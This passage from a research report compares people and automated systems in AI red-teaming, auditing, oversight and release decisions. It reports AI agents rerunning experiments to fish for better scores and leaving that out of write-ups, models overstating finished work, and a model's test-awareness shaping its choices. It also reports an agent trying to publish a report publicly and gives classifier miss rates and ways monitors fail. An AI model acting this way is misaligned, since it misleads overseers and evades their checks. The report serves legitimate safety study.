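The result also depends on how the strategies were sampled and sorted. Anvil's sample might have missed strategies it rarely used, and broader categories would produce more overlap. Even so, a third of the strategies appeared only in the human sample, which is a good reason to keep some human testers. A defender has to consider every strategy because an attacker needs only one that works. The 18 human strategies scored lower on average, but some may become more dangerous when a better attacker uses them.

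However, these 18 strategies may not justify keeping people on this task for long. Anthropic can add them all to Anvil's list of starting strategies and run the comparison again. People still add value if they then produce new strategies, but if they produce none for several rounds, they probably no longer add any on these questions.

### Who decides what counts as a failure

In the cyberattack contest, the expert team reported breaking the safeguards in 11 of the 22 combinations it tried. Anthropic examined the records and found that in nine of the 11, a second model with weaker safeguards or none had written or run some of the attack code. Anthropic's definition required the protected model to carry out every step, so those nine didn't count, and the experts' success rate fell from 50% to 9%.

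Both counts are reasonable, and they measure different things. An engineer measuring one model's safeguards should exclude help from elsewhere. But a real attacker can use any model available, so the public has reason to worry if the protected model made an attack possible that the weaker model couldn't have managed alone. Someone has to choose between these definitions, and the choice here changed the human score by a factor of more than five.

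Outsiders and developers can disagree publicly about whether a jailbreak succeeded. SecurityWeek reported that soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past its restrictions. Anthropic disputed the claim. It later published a detailed list of the cyber harms that the model's classifiers are and are not meant to prevent. It also drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks with partner organisations.

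Automated attackers start from decisions like these. GPT-Red learns from scenarios that already define a successful attack, and Anvil attacked questions that Anthropic had chosen for its bounty. Skye and Eam's agent wrote its own training examples over 12 hours but measured its progress on 338 questions from two existing safety tests. If the definition of a successful attack leaves out a harm, the model can pass even a stronger attacker's tests and still cause that harm.

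The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's advice about threat models matters more now that red teaming can be automated. A human tester with a badly chosen target may notice something worse along the way and report it, but an automated attacker rewarded for one kind of failure has no incentive to do so. A good AI model could help draft threat models and would probably suggest harms that a small team had overlooked. Deciding which harms matter enough to block, when blocking them also means refusing some legitimate users, is partly a question of values.

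### Failures nobody was looking for

Automated attackers can now discover methods that people have not already invented. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of prompt injection that OpenAI describes as novel. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but after further training, the rate fell below 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

But that was a new way to cause a kind of failure that OpenAI had already defined. Finding a kind of failure that no one has defined is harder. The password-guessing and sandbox problems with Claude Fable 5.1, for example, were found outside Anthropic's automated audit. The contests can't measure whether people or AI would be better at this, because their scoring depends on knowing in advance what a failure looks like. Automated audits of behaviour come closer to open-ended search, but they can succeed without defeating a safeguard.

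Real use can reveal attacks that prepared tests miss. Anthropic measured its safeguards against leaks of hidden reasoning by replaying a fixed set of attacks and by examining real customer requests. After several rounds of improvement, the fixed attacks got past the safeguards 0.4% of the time, down from 31.5%. In real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract the reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Claude Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1. These rates may not be strictly comparable, and Anthropic made other improvements over the same period, but the Opus 5 figures suggest that people outside the company were using attacks that its fixed set didn't contain.

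In a fairer contest for this part of the job, a human team and an automated one would get the same model, access and budget, with no list of targets. Each would report whatever it judged the developer should know. A separate panel would then decide which findings were new and how serious they were, without knowing which team had written each report. The organisers could add a third team of people working with AI, to see whether the people improved on the AI alone.

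Until someone runs such a contest, a company with 430 hours of expert time would probably get more out of it if its testers looked for new kinds of harm instead of attacking eight questions that Anvil can break in two days.

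## Experiments with AI investigators and with people who check AI work

Searching for new kinds of harm is more like an audit than an attack. The investigator puts a model through many situations and watches what it does. Developers have automated much of this work too. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, runs an audit in four steps:

1. A researcher writes a short instruction naming the behaviour to look for, such as flattering a user who is wrong.
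2. An auditor model invents a scenario and plays it out over several turns. It writes the user's messages and makes up the results of any tools the target model tries to use.
3. A judge model summarises and scores the transcript, for example from 1 to 10 according to the worst behaviour anywhere in it.
4. A person reads the transcripts with the worst scores and decides which ones show a real problem.

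The main advantage of AI investigators is that they can cover more sessions than a person can. If a model does something alarming in one session out of 1,000, an audit of 4,100 sessions, about the number Anthropic ran on Claude Fable 5.1, has a 98% chance of producing the behaviour at least once. A person who reads 300 transcripts has a 26% chance of seeing it. But the judge still has to flag the problem, because a transcript with a good score will probably never reach a person.

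### Finding faults that researchers planted

Nobody knows how many faults a real model has, so researchers test auditors by planting faults in a model and counting how many the auditors find. Anthropic did this in July 2025 with three kinds of AI agent.

An investigator agent had to discover the hidden goal of a model trained to keep it secret. It could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings. A single investigator succeeded 13% of the time and often fixed on an early guess. Running many investigators and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If each had an independent 13% chance, at least one of just four would find the goal 43% of the time. So the investigators probably made the same mistakes, or the pooling step didn't always select the right finding. Anthropic had earlier given the same challenge to four human teams, and three found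 the goal. Four teams is a small sample, and the same people can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

An evaluation agent wrote tests for behaviours that a researcher had described, and in 88% of runs its test separated models with the behaviour from models without it. A red-teaming agent, given no description, held hundreds of conversations and brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to recognise them. With only ten behaviours, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Anthropic also warns that planted behaviours may not resemble the faults that real models develop.

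Later versions of Petri address another weakness, that a model may behave better when it notices it is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests more realistic. Anthropic says an add-on to the next version can run tests with the target model's real system prompt (its developer's standing instructions) and the real software around the model. That version also connects to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in more depth.

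Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that an independent nonprofit took over Petri's development in May. This should make the tool more credible, but the results still depend on which models do the auditing and judging. Some researchers use one model for both jobs, and if that model doesn't recognise a behaviour as bad, it could miss it both when auditing and when judging.

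### AI researchers against 28 people

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could fix the kinds of problems that audits find on their own. The 2026 study came out of an Anthropic research programme and covered ten alignment failures, which are ways a model acts against what its developers or users want. They included deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in documents.

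For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and started again. The score was based on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. They also beat the untrained model on benchmarks the agents had never seen.

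For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents running for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the computing for the training runs. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200, at $150 an hour.

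The people had a severe handicap because they could not test their ideas. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure, and the comparison used the best one. If all 150 were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the top score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. People proposed about four ideas per failure, and the best of four would be only about one standard deviation above the average.

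The scoring rule also penalized untested ideas heavily because it used a geometric mean. A method that closed 60% of the gap on one benchmark, 50% on another and nothing on a third scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 37%. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities too much to qualify. A trial run would have exposed these problems. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

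They also ran 30 new searches that each started from a human idea and 30 that didn't, and the two groups did about equally well. Human ideas may still have helped both groups, because all the agents had read the same published research, which contains many of them. The agents could also change a starting idea or drop it after a fair trial, and for some failures nearly all of them ended up with the same approach. For flattery, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, following a 2023 paper. When an agent can make dozens of quick attempts, the starting point probably matters much less than the feedback.

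People mainly defined the problem. They chose the ten failures and checked each benchmark by hand, reading about 25 questions and 25 answers. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can already measure, because without a score the agents have nothing to improve.

Even a sensible measure can miss harm. To qualify, a method had to avoid significant damage on three tests of general ability, but these tests were too small to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, yet every winning method passed. Any one of these drops could be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain all ten.

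The approach may also work on larger models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The improved model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

An earlier Anthropic study gives reason for caution about such gains. People and AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. In seven days, two researchers recovered 23% of the performance gap between the two models. The agents recovered 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, but The Decoder reported that the gain then vanished in production.

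### Research that the agents could not do

Two other studies compared AI agents with finished human research, and the agents did badly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours on a specialised chip and no internet access. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes.

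GPT-5.6 Sol's method, apparently copied from older ones, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if we ignore how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Newer models that probably knew the paper from their training data did better but still failed to match the human method, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Chen and colleagues caught their agents doing the same thing. Of the 1,601 methods in their study, they flagged 39 for cheating, 26 of which were reruns. An automated monitor and hidden benchmarks limited the effect of the cheating in that study,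 whereas Epoch AI's researchers had to check the claims themselves.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each, it had six days and $3,000 to spend on model use, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers graded Claude's papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

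The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the study's collaborators, since nine of the 11 who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

Poor judgement was the bigger problem. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and then presented the negative results as findings. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human authors but listed serious flaws alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats when they needed to change course instead.

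Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. The results therefore don't show that AI can already judge research that it can't yet produce. The human graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail, although GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all of the same problems when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with it.

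The lack of a clear score helps to explain these rejections, but Epoch AI's task had a score and the agents still failed. Chen and colleagues chose small models with plenty of room to improve, and the agents could adapt published methods, whereas Epoch AI's agents started from a strong baseline and had to find something new. Epoch AI's agents were also compared with a finished method that its human inventors had tested, a much harder standard than an untested proposal from a day's work.

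*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) supports the same conclusion with results from December. It scored 13 models on 45 AI research tasks, again by how much of the gap to a perfect score they closed. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%. On pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2%. These results show that a clear score isn't enough to make AI research easy for current models, but not that people would do better, since a perfect score may be impossible on some tasks.

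Investigating a model's behaviour involves both kinds of work. Measuring how often a model flatters its users is close to what the agents do well, while noticing that an odd transcript matters and working out what would explain it are closer to the research they failed at.

### Does the person improve on the AI?

People and AI often work together. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. This measures how much a better model helps a person, but an employer deciding whether to keep the person needs to compare the pair with the model working alone.

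For someone who checks an AI's answers, the comparison comes down to two rates:

change in accuracy = catch rate × (1 − AI accuracy) − spoil rate × AI accuracy

The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the checker corrects, and the spoil rate is the share of its right answers that she overrules. Suppose the AI gets 90 of 100 questions right and the checker corrects half of its ten mistakes. That adds five right answers, so she helps only if she spoils fewer than five of the 90 right ones, or one in 18. If the AI improves to 98 right answers, correcting half of its mistakes adds only one, so she has to spoil fewer than one in 98. A checker whose catch and spoil rates stay the same can therefore raise accuracy at first but lower it once the AI improves.

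*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations where the AI was better, and adding AI raised it by 0.46 where the person was better. The pairs beat people working alone by 0.64, so a trial without an AI-only group can make a partnership look much better than it is.

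The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of them used older kinds of AI. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis. Results were better for tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, but there were far fewer of these.

### Where people have added nothing

The clearest recent evidence comes from medicine. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The doctors got almost no benefit from GPT-4, even though it scored 16 points higher on its own than the doctors without it.

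The same group ran a larger trial on treatment decisions, *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025). This time GPT-4 helped. Among 92 doctors, those who used it scored 6.5 points higher than those who didn't. They scored an estimated 0.9 points lower than GPT-4 alone, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 9 points lower to 7 points higher, so the doctors may have added something too small for the trial to detect.

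Both trials used written cases in which somebody had already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an untrained person has to supply those facts. Given the full written scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. The researchers then had 1,298 members of the public act out the same scenarios, some with a model's help and some without. Participants with a model named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time, no better than those without one, and they often left out important details when describing their symptoms to the model. This result does little to support removing people, because a real patient still has to describe the symptoms to somebody.

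Having people approve an agent's commands also adds almost no value, since the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment rarely refused a dangerous command that the classifier had allowed.

### Where people still helped

People did better in a study of code checking. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for mistakes in code. To train it, OpenAI had contractors insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, graders preferred CriticGPT's criticism to a person's 63% of the time.

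People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, but they reported fewer problems that didn't exist. This benefit will shrink if newer critics invent fewer problems, so the 2024 result is weak evidence that a programmer still adds anything today.

Debate is meant for questions that the checker can't answer directly. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two AI models argue for different answers to a question about a story. The judge could not read the story but could see quotations that software had verified. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without a debate.

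People were therefore better judges than the models, but those models are now old. The format also matters, since Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found in 2022 that a single round of arguments did not help people answer hard reading questions. Verified quotations from the story make a debate much easier to judge, but many oversight questions have no comparable text to quote from.

The most useful result for designing oversight comes from *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). It used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and a person's when it wasn't, which worked better than relying on either alone. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 claims right, but only 12 of the 20 on which it is least confident. If a person judges those 20 instead and gets 15 right, the total rises to 93. The person doesn't judge the other 80, so she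 can't introduce errors there. This method depends on the AI being less confident when it is likely to be wrong, and it doesn't catch mistakes the AI makes confidently.

The DeepMind researchers also varied what the AI showed people. Seeing its verdict, explanation and confidence made people rely on it too much. Seeing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

### Accepting what the machine suggests

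Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. It makes a person's errors match the AI's, which removes the main benefit of having two checkers. In their review *Automation Bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) pooled studies of software that advises doctors and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice.

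The effect can be much larger. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

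When the AI's suggestions were right, the radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still wrong over half the time. If a hospital tested its radiologists only on cases where the AI was right, it could not tell which of them were best at catching the AI's mistakes.

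Even people trained to use AI can be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had completed a course on using AI. Some received accurate advice from a language model, and others received advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases. The errors lowered diagnostic scores by 14 points, even though the doctors were free to ignore the advice.

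A model can also become more convincing without becoming more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval, a standard method, and then had people check the answers under time pressure. The models got no better at the tasks, but the share of their wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, but the training rewarded any answer that people approved, including convincing wrong ones.

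An organisation can measure its own checkers much as Anthropic measured its auditing agents, by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many the checkers catch. It also has to count how many correct answers they wrongly reject, or a checker who rejects everything will get a perfect score.

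## Who does what in working systems, and which jobs the rules reserve for people

In documents published in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI describe AI taking part in six of the eight jobs. They leave the other two, setting the criteria and deciding on release, to people.

OpenAI uses automated code review alongside human review, partly because coding agents quickly produce more code than people can check thoroughly (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). People still supply some of the hardest test material. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, partly on difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk.

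| Job | Who does it | Examples | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | People | Anthropic's risk thresholds and scoring scales | September 2026 |
| Building tasks and reference answers | Mostly people | Engineers' past fixes serve as the answers in CoBench | September 2026 |
| Grading | Both | An AI judge grades CoBench; experts grade biology plans | September 2026 |
| Red-teaming | Both | GPT-Red and Anvil work alongside human testers | July–November 2026 |
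| Investigating behaviour | Both | AI runs and scores the audits; staff read some transcripts | September 2026 |
| Approving actions | Mostly AI | A classifier decides; a person steps in after repeated blocks | August–October 2026 |
| Checking the automated checkers | Both | Experts audit some verdicts; Claude reviews draft findings | August–September 2026 |
| Deciding on release | People | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | 2026 |

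"Both" can cover very different amounts of human work. Anthropic's staff read hundreds of transcripts from the audit of Fable 5.1, but the company doesn't say how long this took. Reading 300 transcripts would take ten hours at two minutes each and 100 hours at 20 minutes each. Companies sometimes publish how many hours outside testers worked, but seldom how many hours their own staff worked. They also describe how a procedure is supposed to work, so readers can't tell how carefully people followed it in the week before a launch.

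### Permission prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts for the agent's actions.

That figure alone doesn't prove they are careless, because if one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and a person who reads nothing approves 100%. The experiment with planted commands is better evidence. The paid testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

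Users are more critical when Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. They may reject many of these for reasons of taste, but they have evidently read them. A company with limited human attention would probably benefit more from having people review plans than from having them answer another hundred prompts.

Many approval prompts never appear because users have written rules that let some commands run without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had such a rule, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Nearly all of these users had a rule that allowed either every command or any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers equivalent in practice to allowing every command.

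People also delegate more as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

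Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The figures don't show whether experienced users stop more dangerous actions.

People were also less involved in harder work. When other companies' software used Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

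### How a classifier replaces the prompt

Auto mode hands most of these approvals to a classifier. Anthropic describes the process in its engineering account:

1. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, run without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
2. Other actions, such as running a command or fetching a web page, go to the classifier unless the user has a narrow rule allowing them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It doesn't see the files and web pages that the agent has read either, because they might contain planted instructions.
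3. A fast first stage answers only "block" or "allow", and blocks when in doubt.
4. If the first stage blocks an action, a slower second stage reasons about it and makes the final decision.
5. A blocked agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it stops and a person takes over.

In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. The classifier blocked the attempt and referred the decision to the user.

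Anthropic published error rates for an early version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the harmless actions blocked from 850 to 40 in every 10,000, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. Someone at Anthropic had to decide that this trade-off was worthwhile. People also specify what the classifier should block, starting from more than 20 default rules that users can change. So some of the human work has moved from approving actions to setting the criteria for approval.

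The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to real work, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test can't measure how many dangerous actions both people and the classifier miss.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly decided the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

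Few users seem to do that, and data from real sessions also favours the classifier. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. Both figures are also shares of flagged sessions, so the ratio across all sessions could be quite different if the safety systems flagged sessions in one mode more readily.

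Tests with deliberate attacks are harder to interpret. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without permission checks, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves.

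OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex. The company's documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because a second agent answers the requests that would otherwise go to the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

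- Codex carried out 9,280 inside its sandbox, where nobody has to approve them.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven.
- Codex found a safer alternative to four of the seven and asked the user about the remaining three.

With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests. In tests, the reviewer rejected 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The 99.1% figure measures convenience more than safety, because it counts the users' approvals as correct. OpenAI replaced those users partly because people approve commands they don't fully understand.

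Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor. A person answering the same requests could be deceived or bypassed in the same ways.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that know these systems best, are well into withdrawing people from the review of everyday commands. By April 2026, Auto-review accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI. Auto mode is the default for Claude Code inside Anthropic, and in late October the company was about to make it the default in most of its apps for individuals and teams.

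### Human baselines

To find out whether a model matches skilled people, a developer needs a human baseline, meaning the score people get or the time they take on the same task. Baselines can take years to collect. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has tested 57 people on RNA design since 2018, and Anthropic used their results to judge Mythos 5.1. A second Dyno test, on the protein shells of viruses, has no human baseline.

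METR's best-known measure of AI ability estimates how long a task takes people when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. The Decoder reports an estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

This gets expensive as models improve. If three people attempt each of 50 tasks at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic used in its study of automated researchers, the total cost is $112,500 when each task takes five hours and $2.7 million when each takes 15 working days. The longer tasks would require 18,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work for one person.

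Long tasks also produce worse data because people give up. If half the participants finish in 40 hours and the other half quit after 80, the average time of those who finished is 40 hours, which is far too low for the whole group.

It may also become harder to find out what people can do without AI. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's system card for its November models, quotes the results of two exercises in which teams worked with Mythos 5.2. In one, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. In the other, on rare earths, 14 of 16 said the same.

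Anthropic therefore uses cheaper substitutes. Graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. This avoids paying anyone for three weeks of work, but the result is an opinion rather than a measurement. CoBench takes its reference answers from engineers' past work, which costs little extra but covers only problems that people managed to solve.

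A model that beats a human baseline may still be unable to do the whole job. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on a test of virology knowledge, while experts averaged 22%, but the biologists who worked with it rated its helpfulness at a median of 2 out of 4. Recent models had also beaten the highest human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so the company didn't run those tests on Mythos 5.1.

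Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its researchers. The main reason was that staff who used the model in their daily work saw it often state guesses as facts, exaggerate how much it had finished and ignore important instructions. Human judgement became more important to this decision after the models had beaten the human scores.

### Outside evaluators and the release decision

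Outsiders can't easily check what a company's staff have noticed in their own work. For its evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own. Like Anthropic, METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

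METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. The same terms applied to METR's September observations on Mythos 5.2, published in November (METR, 2026). METR added independent judgement, but Anthropic supplied much of the evidence. On 5 November, METR published a broader assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information.

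Mowshowitz reports that METR, in this broader assessment, estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below its threshold for automated research partly because it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. The two may not measure exactly the same thing, but an estimate of 1.9 that could be as high as three is too uncertain to show whether the company is above or below a doubling. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as over the threshold. Better measurement would narrow the range, but somebody would still have to choose the threshold and decide how much doubt to accept.

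The people deciding also need to know how far to trust the safety tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2's suspicion that it was being tested seemed to affect a choice. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, so a reader can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer than it is. OpenAI added a related caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, noting that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

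### What the law requires of a person

The main laws on advanced AI don't reserve grading, red-teaming or investigation for people. They mostly require that a person can intervene, or that a company discloses how it manages risk.

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rule on human oversight. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated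 products.

An organisation can prove that it has assigned a trained overseer much more easily than it can prove that the overseer is effective. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. For remote biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces in security footage, it requires two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

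A second reviewer adds little unless both are paying attention. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If two of them checked every command and their lapses were independent, they would catch 1 − 0.864², or about 25%, far below the classifier's 89%. Coding agents aren't normally high-risk systems under the Act, but the same arithmetic applies to any routine check.

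The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the testing of the most capable models. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. They also agree to assign clear responsibility for managing risk, including oversight by senior management or the board. The code doesn't require evaluators to work by hand, so an outside firm could meet the testing requirement by running an automated attacker.

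California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk and how they use third parties to do it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to hire any, but a developer that used none would have to say so. Developers must also describe their internal governance, but they can choose who is responsible. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

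Companies' own rules can be more specific about which actions need a person. Claude Code's classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This ensures that a person makes the choice, though they may do so without thinking about it first.

Anthropic argues against laws requiring people to approve every agent action, saying such approvals add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its experiment supports the argument. A law requiring oversight to be effective would need a way to measure that, such as testing how well approvers handle planted commands.

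## What the market for annotation shows

No major AI law requires developers to buy human annotation, so their spending on it is some evidence of what they think people still add. That spending has grown quickly. Developers used to pay large numbers of people to tag images and rate chatbot answers, but now they increasingly pay professionals to write hard tasks and the criteria an AI judge can use to grade answers.

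### From labels to criteria

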